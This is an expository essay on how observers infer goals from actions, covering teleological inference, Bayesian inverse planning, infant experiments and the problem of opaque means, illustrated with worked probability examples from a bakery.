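# Inferring goals from actions when the observer cannot tell which ends the actions serve

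## Goals, means and how an observer infers a goal

Goal ascription means working out what someone's action is for. In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) gives the example of someone drilling a corkscrew into the cork of a wine bottle. An onlooker who is familiar with corkscrews knows at once that the goal is to open the bottle, even though it is still shut and nobody has stated the goal. Philosophers, developmental psychologists and computer scientists have all asked how the onlooker gets from the movement to the goal, and many answer roughly that the onlooker picks the outcome that the action would be a good way to achieve. This is called teleological inference, from *telos*, the Greek word for an end. It fails when the onlooker can't tell what the action would be a good way to achieve, a difficulty known as opaque means.

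Correctly identifying a person's goal helps an observer learn from their actions, guess what they will do next, and help them. Someone who can see that a stranger is trying to open a nut may learn a new way of opening nuts. Butterfill (2012) points out in *Interacting Mindreaders* that even failures are informative. If a person who is after peanuts reaches for a closed container and misses, the observer has a clue to where the peanuts are.

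### Goals, side effects and intentions

A goal of an action is an outcome to which the action is directed, and every action also has outcomes that are not its goals. In Butterfill's example, Hannah kicks a ball, which stops her sisters from scoring but also breaks a window. When someone complains about the window, Hannah can truthfully reply that breaking it was not the goal of her kick, which was only to halt her sisters' advance. A goal need not be achieved. If the ball had rolled past her sisters and into the net, stopping them would still have been the goal.

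In everyday English, "goal" can also mean something in a person's head. Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, reserve the term "goal state" for a state of mind, such as an intention, that gives an action its goal. The goal of Hannah's action is an outcome in the game, the sisters' failure to score, and her goal state is her intention to stop them. This distinction allows for an observer who identifies the goal without thinking about the intention.

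A means is an action considered as a way of bringing about some outcome, and one action can be a means to several outcomes in a row. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *‘Obsessed with goals’*, imagine watching a friend pour water from a bottle into a cup. She might be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, warming or cooling the cup, measuring the water, storing it, or just playing with wet things. Filling the cup and emptying the bottle are rival explanations of what she is doing. But she might also be filling the cup in order to drink from it, in which case filling it is both the goal of the pouring and a step towards drinking. An observer can therefore be right about one goal in the sequence without knowing the next.

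### The principle of rational action

The pouring itself doesn't show which of these answers is correct. Csibra and Gergely call this an inverse problem, in which the observer must work back from an effect to its cause and many causes would fit. Vision has the same difficulty, because countless arrangements of solid objects would cast the same flat image on the retina. The visual system relies on assumptions that usually hold, such as that light comes from above, and makes mistakes when they don't, as when a scene is lit by a lamp on the floor. Csibra and Gergely suggest that inferring goals is easier for non-human animals than for people, because an animal can check what it sees against a short list of rewards such as food and shelter, while for a human observer almost anything could be a goal.

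Goal ascription becomes manageable if the observer assumes that agents are reasonably efficient. Csibra and Gergely proposed this as the "principle of rational action" in a short 1998 article, *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*. Under this principle, a goal explains an action if, and only if, the observer sees the action as "the most justifiable action towards that goal state" that the circumstances allow. The circumstances matter because climbing over a wall is an efficient way to reach a friend only when the wall is in the way. The observer therefore has to fit together the action, the outcome and the surroundings, and can in principle use any two of them to work out the third.

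### Five premises and a conclusion

Butterfill takes this principle as a rough starting point and spells out what an observer would have to know. Call the outcome under consideration G. The premises, somewhat simplified, are these:

1. The action is directed to some goal or other.
2. Actions of this type can normally bring about outcomes like G in situations like this one.
3. No other type of action that such agents typically have available would normally be a significantly better means to G here.
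4. G is something that agents of this type typically find desirable.
5. No other outcome is at least comparably desirable to such agents while also satisfying premises 2 and 3.

From these the observer concludes:

6. G is a goal of the action.

Suppose a woman is pressing and twisting half a lime on a reamer (a ridged cone for squeezing citrus fruit), and that G is getting the juice out.

Premise 1 excludes slips, twitches and falls, so the observer has to be able to tell a purposive movement from one that just happens to a person. Otherwise, the observer will infer goals from accidents. For example, if a guest trips and empties a glass over his rival, the observer will conclude that the guest meant to soak him, because the movement was a quick and effective way to do it.

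For premise 2, the observer needs causal knowledge, in this case of what a ridged cone does to a lime. The means are opaque to someone who has never seen the tool, who may have no reason to consider juice as a candidate goal. The word "normally" also allows the observer to identify the goal of a failed attempt. If the lime is dry, the twisting produces no juice, but twisting of that type normally would.

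Premise 3 requires comparing the woman's action with things she isn't doing. An example from Csibra and Gergely shows why. A friend pours hot coffee from one cup into another, washes the empty cup, pours the coffee back, washes the second cup, and repeats this several times. The routine is an absurd way to wash cups, since anyone who wanted clean cups would get rid of the coffee first, but it makes good sense as a way to cool coffee quickly without watering it down. An observer who didn't know about better ways to wash cups would have no grounds for rejecting clean cups as the goal. The observer also needs to know about the agent, because the comparison covers only alternatives that agents of her type typically have.

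Premise 4 is about preferences. Running for a bus reliably makes people sweat, and by premises 2 and 3 alone, sweating is about as good a candidate for the goal as catching the bus. The observer chooses the bus because people generally want to catch buses and generally don't want to arrive sweaty. An observer who didn't know what this kind of agent likes couldn't make that choice, which makes it hard to infer the goals of unfamiliar animals and of people with unusual tastes.

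Premise 5 deals with ties between possible goals. If a cook goes to fetch two raw eggs, making a frittata and making a soufflé explain the action equally well. The observer needs to have considered other goals and found none that explains the action as well, and failing to think of one isn't enough. Butterfill accepts that the inference can't be used when there is a tie.

Chains of means and ends are a problem for premise 5 if it is read strictly. Twisting the lime is a means to juice, and also to the marinade that the juice is for. The marinade is at least as desirable as the juice, so it seems to be a competitor, and the inference would then fail in ordinary cases. The natural fix is to count as competitors only outcomes that aren't on the same chain as G. This is consistent with the conclusion, which is that G is *a* goal of the action, not that it is the only one.

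Butterfill argues that the premises support the conclusion by supposing that all five are true and the conclusion false. By premise 1 the action has some goal, which must then be something other than G. By premise 5, either the action isn't a normal means to that other goal, or the agent passed up a significantly better means to it, or agents like her typically want it a good deal less than G. So the woman has made a mistake, or has unusual tastes or abilities, or the situation isn't normal. All of these happen, but an observer may often reasonably assume that none of them has, and then the inference can yield knowledge. It remains defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn it.

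### Doing without beliefs

None of the premises is about what the agent believes or intends. Premise 4 comes closest, but it concerns what agents of a given type typically find desirable. An observer can know that squirrels typically go for nuts without attributing any thoughts to a particular squirrel. Butterfill gives the example of two people at a table with a few objects in plain view. When one reaches for a toy duck, it seems the other can know that his goal is to grasp it without considering what he thinks about the duck, or whether he thinks anything.

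Csibra and Gergely make the same point with the riddle of why the chicken crossed the road. One answer is that it crossed to get to the other side, and another is that it *wanted* to be on the other side. The first explains the crossing by an outcome that comes after it, and the second by a mental state that comes before it. Yet people judge both answers by whether being on the other side makes crossing the road a sensible thing to do. Csibra and Gergely think young children start with explanations of the first kind and add beliefs and desires later.

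Simpler explanations of how an observer infers a goal sometimes fail. Suppose Ayesha is looking for chocolate (the case comes from Butterfill and Apperly). The chocolate is behind a green screen, but she wrongly believes it is behind a red one. An observer who goes only by the facts will expect a chocolate-seeker to head for the green screen, so when Ayesha heads for the red one, chocolate no longer looks like her goal. Pretend play causes a similar problem. When a child sips from an empty cup, the actual state of the cup doesn't justify the action.

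A sceptic might say that talk of goals without minds is only shorthand, and that anyone who explains an action by saying "to get to the other side" has tacitly attributed a desire. Csibra and Gergely concede that their experiments with infants can't exclude this, but they suggest a test. Autistic children often have difficulty with tasks that require attributing mental states, so on the sceptic's view they should also have difficulty interpreting simple goal-directed actions. Csibra and Gergely expected that they wouldn't, though nobody had yet run the study when they wrote. Butterfill's claim is safer than theirs because it concerns what evidence could justify ascribing a goal, and he takes no position on the mental processes involved in ascribing one.

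### Planning run backwards

A planner starts with a goal, looks for a best available means of achieving it, and acts on that. An observer starts with an action, looks for an outcome that the action would be a best available means of achieving, and infers that this outcome is the goal. Butterfill (2021), in *Goals and Targets*, compares the two inferences to show that they rely on the same relation between means and goals, used in opposite directions.

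This suggests that an observer could infer goals using the planning capacity she already has. In his lecture notes *Mindreading & Joint Action*, Butterfill describes a test she could apply. An outcome G is a candidate goal if she would plan to do what the agent is doing if she had to produce G in this situation, and if G is desirable. The method depends on the observer and the agent planning alike. Csibra and Gergely object that it won't work for actions the observer couldn't perform, or for agents with very different bodies. Inferring a goal also takes more work than planning, because a planner begins with one goal, whereas an observer may have to try many.

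### The same inference with probabilities

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. They call it Bayesian inverse planning, because it uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to reverse a model of how agents plan. In its simplest form the rule is:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

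The observer wants to find the left-hand side, the probability that the agent has a certain goal given what she has just done. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The second, the prior, is how probable the goal was before the observer saw her act. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

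Back in the kitchen, suppose there are just two candidates, juicing the lime and peeling it, and that they start out equally probable at 0.5 each. The other numbers are invented too. Someone who wanted juice would twist the lime on the reamer with probability 0.8. Someone who wanted to peel it would do so with probability 0.05, since a reamer is a poor peeler. Then:

P(juicing | twisting) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.425 ≈ 0.94

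If this cook peels nine limes for every one she juices, the priors become 0.1 for juicing and 0.9 for peeling. Juicing is still more likely, at 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64, but the observer should be much less confident.

Butterfill's premises all have counterparts here. The likelihood covers premises 2 and 3, because an action is probable given a goal only if it is an effective means to that goal and not much worse than the alternatives. The prior corresponds to premise 4. Premise 5 corresponds to the rescaling, which divides the total probability among the candidate goals. Premise 1 is built in, because every hypothesis on the list is a goal.

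The probabilistic version handles ties better. Suppose the choice is between juice for a marinade and juice for a cocktail, and the likelihood of twisting the lime is 0.8 for both. The likelihoods cancel, so the observer's probabilities don't change. This result is sensible and more informative than declaring the inference unusable. But the calculation can mislead her if the list of possible goals omits the true one. If juicing isn't listed, the probabilities of the other goals still add up to 1, and one of them may well be high.

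In Baker and colleagues' model, the likelihoods come from a simulated planner. The planner works in a Markov decision problem, a mathematical description of the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each state, and where those actions lead and what they cost. The situations in the study were simple mazes. At each moment the agent could stay where it was or move in one of eight directions. A step north, south, east or west cost 1 unit, and a diagonal step cost √2 because it covered more distance. Staying put also cost 1, and the costs ended once the agent reached its goal, so the best plan was always the route with the lowest total cost. In the model, agents are more likely to choose better actions but can make errors, so one odd step does not rule a goal out. Computer scientists call the general approach inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward function takes the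 place of the goal.

Baker and colleagues also leave beliefs out of this model. The action depends only on the goal and the surroundings, and the agent is treated as though it could see everything. They describe this as a special case of a fuller account that would include beliefs. In three experiments, adults watched animated figures move through mazes and judged a figure's goal while it was still moving, judged in retrospect what its goal had been earlier, or predicted what it would do next. Baker and colleagues report that inverse planning predicted these judgements with fair quantitative accuracy, and that people could also handle agents who changed their minds or had a stop to make on the way. This is good evidence about adults looking at mazes, where the layout is visible and everyone knows what moving north does. A kitchen full of unfamiliar gadgets would be a harder test, because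 observers wouldn't know what many of the actions do.

### Two experiments with infants

*Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presented an earlier version of the model, which was also meant to capture what babies do before they can talk. Most of the evidence on babies comes from a method called habituation. The experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, then shows two altered events. If the infant looks longer at one, the experimenter concludes that its difference from the original mattered more to the infant.

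In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method with infants of six and nine months. They watched a hand reach out and grasp one of two toys, say a teddy rather than a ball, until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The hand now either took its old path and grasped the ball, or took a new path and grasped the teddy again. The infants looked longer when the hand took the old path to the new toy, whereas infants following only the movement should have found the new path more interesting. As Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) describe the result, the infants recovered interest when the object changed but not when only the location did. Other researchers have since obtained the effect with agents that pick the object up or move their whole body towards it. But Csibra and Gergely report that infants did not expect the hand to return to the same toy if it had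 merely touched the toy in an unfamiliar manner.

Csibra objects that Woodward's infants may simply have distinguished one end state from another, without seeing the reach as a means of getting the toy. Butterfill raises a related worry by distinguishing an action's goal from its target, the thing it is directed towards. Grasping a teddy and pushing it away are different goals with the same target, and the infants needed only to keep track of the target to respond as they did. The experiment also did not vary how efficient the reach was, so it does not test premise 3.

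An experiment that Gergely, Csibra and two colleagues published in 1995 does test premise 3. The subjects were 12 months old, and the agents were circles on a screen. A small circle approached a large one by jumping over a barrier between them. After the infants had habituated to this, the barrier was removed. In one test event the small circle went straight to the large one, a movement the infants had not seen before. In the other it jumped as before, although there was no longer anything to jump over. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump, which is hard to explain if they attended only to movements. It is what we would expect if they took contact with the large circle as the goal and expected the shortest route to it. In a control condition the barrier stood behind the small circle from the beginning, so the jump had never served any purpose, and the infants showed no such preference.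 Csibra, pooling the study with a follow-up from 1999, reports the same pattern at nine months.

These infants saw the ball arrive, so they didn't have to work out the goal from the action alone. Csibra and his colleagues later showed twelve-month-olds a big ball chasing a small one, but never a capture. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap, and the big one detoured round the barriers before the chase disappeared off the screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour than if it went straight through. When they revealed where the chase had gone, infants looked longer if the big ball passed the stationary small one than if it stopped beside it. Csibra takes this to mean that the infants had inferred the goal from what the ball did and the obstacles around it, which is teleological inference in the full sense.

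### Does an observer have to be able to do it herself?

Infants can reach for things at six months but mostly can't at three months, and in Woodward's task three-month-olds look equally at both test events. One explanation is that people understand actions through their own ability to perform them. The motor account of goal tracking makes this idea more precise by proposing that watching an action triggers some of the same processes that would occur in the observer if she were performing it. In the version Butterfill describes, the observer's motor system represents several possible outcomes of the action and starts something like planning for each one, which generates predictions about how the movement should continue. When an outcome's predictions fail, its representation weakens. If the process works, the outcome that remains is the actual goal.

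Several findings fit this account. Adults watching someone stack blocks look ahead to where the hand is going, just as they do when they stack blocks themselves. Infants who can reach tend to do the same when they watch a reach, while younger ones do not. The looking ahead seems to stop when a mechanical claw replaces the hand. After three-month-olds wore "sticky mittens", which let them pick up toys by touching them, they passed Woodward's test, while others of the same age failed. In another study, sucking on a dummy that held the tongue still interfered with six-month-olds' tracking of speech movements that depend on the tongue, but a dummy that constrained the lips did not. Butterfill regards these findings as significant but inconclusive, since they might show only that motor ability makes goal tracking easier.

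The jumping ball is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the motor account. Infants don't move by contracting, expanding and jumping over a rectangle, so it's hard to see how their motor systems could represent this movement. Butterfill guesses that when young infants seem to follow the goals of such objects, they are really following targets. That would save the strong version, but few experiments have been designed to tell whether infants are following goals or targets.

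Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, proposed a different reason for the three-month-olds' failure. In Woodward's original task, the hand always goes to the same toy and the same place, so the evidence fits either as the goal equally well. Older infants have learned that reaches are usually for objects. Younger ones may not have learned this yet, and if so, they are right to look equally at both events. In Bayesian terms, the two goals have equal likelihoods, and the age groups differ in their priors.

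To test this, they showed three-month-olds evidence that distinguished between the two possibilities. The first experiment included 20 infants, and each of the others included 24. To make the effect of the action obvious, the objects changed colour and a bell rang whenever the hand made contact. Average looking times in the test were as follows.

| What the infants saw first | Looking when the object changed | Looking when the place changed |
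|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaches for one object in one place | 22.00 s | 22.02 s |
| 2. Reaches for one object in two places | 13.21 s | 9.52 s |
| 3. Reaches to one place for two objects | 7.33 s | 13.23 s |
| 4. As in 3, but the actor sits elsewhere in the test, so every path is new | 9.25 s | 14.99 s |
| 5. As in 2, but the hand drops passively and the actor looks away | 11.43 s | 11.60 s |

Given ambiguous evidence, the infants showed no preference. When the actor had pursued one object from place to place, they looked longer if he switched objects, and when he had kept to one place, they looked longer if he left it. The fourth experiment shows that they weren't just following the path of the hand. In the fifth, the infants formed no expectation when a hand fell onto the object, which is consistent with their respecting premise 1.

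The study has weaknesses. The first experiment took place in a laboratory and the others over video calls, with a different actor and different objects, and the difference between the results of the first and second was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The fifth experiment changed the actor's gaze, the movement of the arm and the side of the hand together, so it can't show which of them the infants relied on. An object and a place are both targets in Butterfill's sense, so these results don't show that three-month-olds work out which means is best for which end. On that question, Woo and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which infants of the same age watched someone reach over a barrier to a ball. Once the barrier was gone, the infants expected a direct reach, provided that touching the ball had made it light up.

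Together, these findings are strong evidence against the idea that infants must learn to reach before they can see a reach as having a goal. Woo and colleagues also object on conceptual grounds that this idea doesn't explain how infants come to understand their own goals. The motor account itself is harder to rule out. Butterfill had stated its central claim in terms of what infants can *represent* motorically, which may go beyond what they can do, and he counts the clumsy swipes of a baby who can't yet grasp as similar enough to reaching in many contexts. A defender could therefore accept all the data in the table and still hold the account. Liu (2021), a co-author of the study of three-month-olds, listed as an open question whether infants have a coherent theory that connects what people want, see and make happen.

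The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on goal ascription in general. Butterfill is clear that the motor account is not an alternative to the principle of rational action. Both sides hold that the observer identifies the goal by finding an outcome to which the action is a best available means, and they disagree only about whether the observer does this by reasoning or through the motor system.

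## When the observer cannot tell what an action is a means to

Whether an observer infers goals by reasoning or through her motor system, she needs to know what the action can bring about. Butterfill illustrates this with two cases of tool use. In one, someone juices a lime with a reamer. In the other, a baker scores dough with a lame, a small blade for cutting the surface of a loaf. The baker's goal is to stop the loaf from cracking, since an uncut loaf tends to burst where its crust is weakest as it swells in the oven. An observer who knows about reamers but has never come across a lame may be able to identify only the first person's goal.

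Butterfill calls this the problem of opaque means. An observer who can't tell which ends an action is a means to may be unable to identify its goal. He assumes that nobody explains the blade to her, she doesn't see it used repeatedly, and she has no convention to go by. The purpose of the cut would be obvious to another baker, so whether a means is opaque depends on who is watching.

### What the observer no longer knows

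The observer can still support two of the five premises of teleological inference. She can see that the baker is cutting on purpose (premise 1), and she knows that bakers don't want burst loaves (premise 4). But she has no reason to believe premise 2, that cutting dough normally prevents cracks. So she can't support premise 3 either, because she would need some idea of how well cutting works to compare it with other ways of preventing cracks.

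Premise 5 excludes rival goals, and the observer can get this wrong without noticing, because she can't tell a rival she has failed to recognise from the absence of one. Suppose she knows that cuts leave a pattern on the crust. She may settle on decoration as the goal, find that premises 1 to 4 fit it, and see no rival because she doesn't associate cutting with preventing cracks.

This makes it harder to learn new techniques from other people. An observer who relies on teleological inference alone can tell that a stranger is trying to open a nut only if she already knows that his technique opens nuts. The inference therefore fails for unfamiliar techniques, which are the ones she has most to learn from, so she needs some other evidence of his goal.

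### Where the problem arises

Butterfill claims only that failing to recognise an action as a means to its goal is sometimes an obstacle to identifying that goal, and not always an insurmountable one. He describes the point as neither novel nor surprising. He thinks the problem may rarely trouble human adults, who know a lot about how things work and can ask about the rest. It matters more for observers with little communicative skill, insight into other minds or shared culture, such as young children.

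He also says that this is a problem for observers, not for theories of mindreading, the process of working out thoughts and actions from bodily movements. If people identify goals partly by knowing what actions achieve, we should expect people who lack that knowledge to get stuck, so it is not evidence against the theory when they do.

Butterfill describes three kinds of action that are likely to be opaque. One is using an unfamiliar tool, such as the lame. In this case the observer lacks ordinary causal knowledge, which a few facts about bread would supply.

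Another case is a long series of steps, as in making spirit from grain. A distiller soaks barley, lets it sprout, dries it, grinds it, and much later heats a fermented liquid. An observer can easily tell that he is wetting the grain, but hardly anyone wants wet grain for its own sake, and the connection with whisky is hard to see. Butterfill points to three features that make such cases difficult. The steps don't form a sequence the observer knows, so she can't predict the next step from the last. Some steps can come in different orders, so the process may look different from one batch to the next. The distiller also does other things in between, so she is unsure which of his actions belong together.

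Communicative gestures are even harder to interpret. If someone points at one of two upturned cups to show you where some food is, the pointing doesn't lift the cup or bring the food closer. It helps you find the food only if you recognise that this is its purpose. So to see the pointing as a means to your finding the food, you must already have recognised the purpose you were hoping to infer. Butterfill calls this a Gricean circle, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that to mean something is to intend an audience to respond by recognising that intention. Learning more about cups and fingers would not solve this problem. Butterfill suggests that this may be why chimpanzees in one experiment could use a failed reach to find food but could not reliably use a helpful point.

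### Ignorance and error

An observer who doesn't understand an action may know that she doesn't, or she may have the wrong idea about it. Bayes' rule shows how different the results are in these two cases. Suppose a visitor to the bakery thinks the baker is either preventing cracks or marking the loaf to tell it from the others. The visitor starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, and the baker's actual goal is to prevent cracks. The numbers here are invented.

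If the visitor has no idea what cuts do to bread, he has no reason to think the cut more likely under one goal than under the other. Say that he puts the likelihood at 0.3 for both:

P(preventing cracks | cut) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.5

The observer's belief about the goal doesn't change, and it wouldn't have changed with any other likelihood that the two goals shared. If he had started at 0.8 because bakers generally worry about cracks, he would have stayed at 0.8. So an ignorant observer can still have a sensible opinion about the goal, but it has to come entirely from what he already knew about bakers.

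Now take a visitor with a mistaken theory. He has noticed that a nick in a piece of cloth is where a tear starts, and he supposes that a cut makes a loaf more likely to split. In his view, someone who wanted to prevent cracks would make the cut with a probability of only 0.1, while someone who wanted to mark the loaf would make it with a probability of 0.6. Then:

P(preventing cracks | cut) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 0.14

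This visitor now assigns the false goal a probability of 0.86. He applied the rule correctly, but his assumption about bread was wrong, and he would have been better off not watching. He is also less likely to discover his mistake, because he thinks he knows what the blade is for and so lacks the ignorant visitor's obvious reason to ask. If he wants to help, he may act on the false goal and offer the baker a set of labels.

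An observer who doesn't know what an action is a means to can also end up wrong about the goal. If she has never heard of scoring, she may leave the true goal off her list and divide all the probability among false ones. She could reserve some probability for goals she hasn't thought of, but she would then have to decide how likely the cut is given a goal she can't name, and she can't work that out from anything she sees in the bakery.

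### Three difficulties that look similar

An action that serves several known ends equally well leaves an observer's probabilities unchanged, just like the ignorant visitor's. If a cook fetches two eggs that could be for a frittata or a soufflé, learning more about eggs won't tell the observer which dish is coming, but learning about the cook's plans would. With the lame, a lesson about bread would be enough to change the visitor's likelihoods.

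An agent can also fail or make a mistake. Failure alone need not hide the goal, as with the dry lime. A harder case is a baker who hangs a horseshoe over the oven to keep his loaves from cracking. The observer knows that horseshoes have no effect on bread, so the baker is wrong about the means. When she can't think of any end that an action serves, either she or the agent is confused, and the two situations can look alike to her. An overconfident observer will assume the agent is confused, and will wrongly conclude that the lame is as useless for baking as the horseshoe.

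Butterfill separates opaque means from what he calls the problem of false belief. Suppose there are two closed boxes on a table, one containing an owl and the other a cat. You want the cat and believe it is in the north box, so you reach for that box. Ayesha, watching, has good reason to think you know the cat is in the south box, but she is wrong. She may then justifiably conclude that you want the owl.

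Ayesha knows what reaching for a box achieves, so the means isn't opaque to her. She goes wrong because she doesn't realise that you and she differ about where the cat is, and knowing what you believe would correct her. Butterfill thinks both problems arise easily for observers who can't yet communicate well, have limited insight into other minds and know little about how things work, so the same child may well face both.

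### Stopping at the means

Experiments with infants show what an observer may do when she doesn't understand what a step is for. Sommerville and Woodward (2005), in *Pulling out the intentional structure of action*, studied how infants understand someone pulling a cloth to get a toy. A woman sat behind two cloths, each with a different toy at its far end. She pulled one cloth towards her and picked up the toy. After the infants lost interest, the experimenters swapped the toys. The woman then grasped either the same cloth, which now had the other toy on it, or the other cloth, which now had her original toy.

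Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the woman grasped the old cloth with the new toy on it, which suggests that they understood pulling the cloth as a way to get a particular toy. Ten-month-olds showed no consistent pattern as a group. In a control condition, the toy sat beside the cloth instead of on it. The woman made the same movements in the same order and ended up with the toy, but pulling the cloth did not bring it closer. Twelve-month-olds who saw this did not treat her grasp of the cloth as directed at the toy. So they had taken into account whether the pull helped, rather than just associating the cloth with whatever came next.

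Sommerville and Woodward compared the ten-month-olds' results with how well each infant could solve cloth-pulling problems. The more skilled infants paid more attention to the connection between the woman and the toy, while the less skilled paid more attention to the connection between the woman and the cloth. This correlation might arise simply because skill and understanding both improve as infants mature.

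Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues (2015), in *Shifting goals*, therefore tried to change infants' skill at pulling cloths. They gave 48 eight-month-olds practice and counted a solution as planned if the infant kept looking at the toy during one continuous pull and touched it within three seconds. The infants produced planned solutions on an average of 6.4 of 13 trials, and they improved over the session. Their success was related to whether they later treated the woman's pull as directed at the cloth or at the toy. A second experiment, in which other infants watched or had no training, indicated that the effect depended on infants doing the pulling themselves. This makes it doubtful that the less successful infants only lacked information. They had all seen the toy arrive at the end of the cloth, but they may have been too occupied with the cloth to use this information.

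This kind of misreading can affect whom an infant regards as helpful. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents who help others* (Woo and Spelke, 2023) describes a puppet show in which a bear struggled to open one of two boxes, each with a toy inside. Two rabbits helped the bear open the box, and the bear grasped the toy. The experimenters then swapped the toys while the rabbits were present. One rabbit opened the box the bear had struggled with, which now held the other toy, and the second rabbit opened the box that now held the toy the bear had grasped. Fifteen-month-olds favoured the rabbit that gave access to the toy the bear had grasped, whereas eight-month-olds favoured the one that opened the original box.

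The younger infants might have liked a rabbit only because it copied the bear. Woo and Spelke ran two more experiments to test whether this was the reason or whether the infants thought the bear wanted that box open. They ran another to repeat the comparison between ages. They conclude that the preferences reflected what the children understood of the bear's goal.

The eight-month-olds were partly right, because opening the box was a goal of the bear's action as well as a means to the toy. Their mistake was to treat it as the final goal, which made no difference until the toys changed places. In general, an observer who mistakes a means for the final goal will predict the agent's behaviour correctly as long as the agent still needs that means.

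Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) used this in a test for machines, the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*. In their animations, a barrier blocks a shape's path to an object. The shape fetches a key and puts it into a lock, which removes the barrier, and then goes to the object. When the barrier is later absent or no longer blocks the way, an observer who understood the key as a means should expect the shape to go directly to the object, while one who thought the key was the goal should expect the shape to fetch it again. The deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tested failed to show infant-like reasoning on the benchmark as a whole.

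### Taking the movement as the goal

An observer who can't find any end beyond the action can instead conclude that the agent simply wanted to move that way. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, found that adults often do this. They showed 128 people an animated character who jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped again, and slid to the other side. For 26 of them, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, and the character's movements put the balls into boxes of the same colour. All 26 said that the character intended to sort the balls. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space, and 50 of them said that the character intended to make the movements.

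These answers matched what people expected Tim to do next. Of the 43 participants who had named the movements and no outside goal, 36 expected the left-right pattern to continue. Of the 26 who had seen the same empty scene but thought of an outside goal, such as reaching for something overhead, 15 expected it to continue, about as many as would by guessing.

People might have described the movements only because they had nothing better to say. To test this, Schachner and Carey ran a second experiment in which they asked 60 participants what Tim was keeping secret, a question that none of them could answer. Nobody gave the movements as his secret, and 42 said that they didn't know or that there was no secret. The same experiment showed that the action has to look deliberate. When Tim appeared asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path, none of 30 people took the movements as his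 intention, compared with 14 of 30 when he moved by himself.

In a third experiment, Tim held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it. When he only hopped towards the box, none of 30 people thought hopping was the goal. In four other versions he also hopped away again, which is an inefficient way to reach the box, and between 33% and 43% of people thought hopping was the goal. The proportion didn't rise steadily as he went back and forth more often, so the amount of repetition doesn't explain the difference. Schachner and Carey conclude that people take a movement as the goal when it is clearly intentional and isn't an efficient way to achieve any plausible outside goal.

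### A mistake or a reasonable default?

Schachner and Carey argue that good Bayesian reasoners would behave in roughly this way. People might want to make countless different movements for their own sake, so each one has a tiny prior probability. The general idea that Tim wanted to move somehow fits anything he might do, so what he did gives it little support. They compare this to a computer that prints either even numbers or powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, powers of two are the better bet, even though both numbers are even. An outside goal that fits the movement has the same kind of advantage, and an observer should conclude that the movement itself was the goal only when no such outside goal is available.

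Sometimes this last resort is correct. People dance, exercise and perform rituals, and several participants said Tim was doing one of these things in the empty scene. An observer who assumed that every action has an outside end would misunderstand all three.

"No plausible outside end" can mean that there is visibly nothing to achieve or only that the observer can't think of anything. Tim's surroundings were visibly empty, so participants had good reason to think that there was nothing for him to achieve, though about a third of them still supplied an end. A visitor who doesn't know what a lame does has much weaker grounds, because he knows only that he can't think of an end. If he concludes that the baker cuts dough for the sake of cutting it, he is treating his own ignorance as a fact about her. The blade should make him doubt that conclusion, since people seldom make special tools for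 movements that achieve nothing. Schachner and Carey didn't test adults with unfamiliar tools, so we can't tell from their results how often people make this mistake.

Children's copying raises the same question, because children sometimes imitate every detail of what an adult does, including steps that contribute nothing to the result. They may wrongly believe that the useless steps are necessary. Schachner and Carey propose that in other cases children think the movements are part of what the adult wants, perhaps alongside an external goal such as opening a box. Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, had an adult make a toy mouse hop across a table. Infants copied the hopping and the sound effects when there was no house for the mouse to go into, but were much less likely to copy the exact movement when the adult hopped it into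 a house. We would expect this if they took the hopping as the goal only when there was no other. But an infant with nothing else to copy might hop the mouse without having any opinion about the adult's goal.

Learners often benefit from mistaking an opaque movement for the goal. An apprentice who thinks the cut itself is the goal will copy its depth and angle exactly, so her loaves won't burst. But she will have trouble when she switches to a dough that needs a different cut, or when the blade breaks and she has to decide whether a kitchen knife would do.

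## What repetition, results and demonstrations reveal

An apprentice who copies the baker's cut without knowing what it is for may learn more by waiting for the bread to come out of the oven, watching the baker on other days, or finding a baker who is willing to show her.

An observer watching a baker make a cut needs to find out what the cut does and which of its effects the baker intends. Most research on children's copying is about learning what actions do, but an observer can learn this and still be unsure of the goal.

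### Seeing the result

Suppose the apprentice sees a scored loaf come out of the oven without cracks. She can now guess that the baker might score loaves to prevent cracking, a goal she may not have thought of. But the loaf might not have cracked even without the cuts, so she also needs to see what happens to loaves that the baker leaves uncut.

Even if she becomes sure that cutting prevents cracks, she has to allow for its other effects. The cut also leaves a mark, which could help the baker tell one loaf from another. Say that the apprentice starts with a probability of 0.5 for each goal. She now thinks that a baker who wanted to prevent cracks would make the cut with a probability of 0.9, and that one who wanted to mark the loaf would make it with a probability of 0.6. (These numbers are invented too.) Then:

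P(preventing cracks | cut) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

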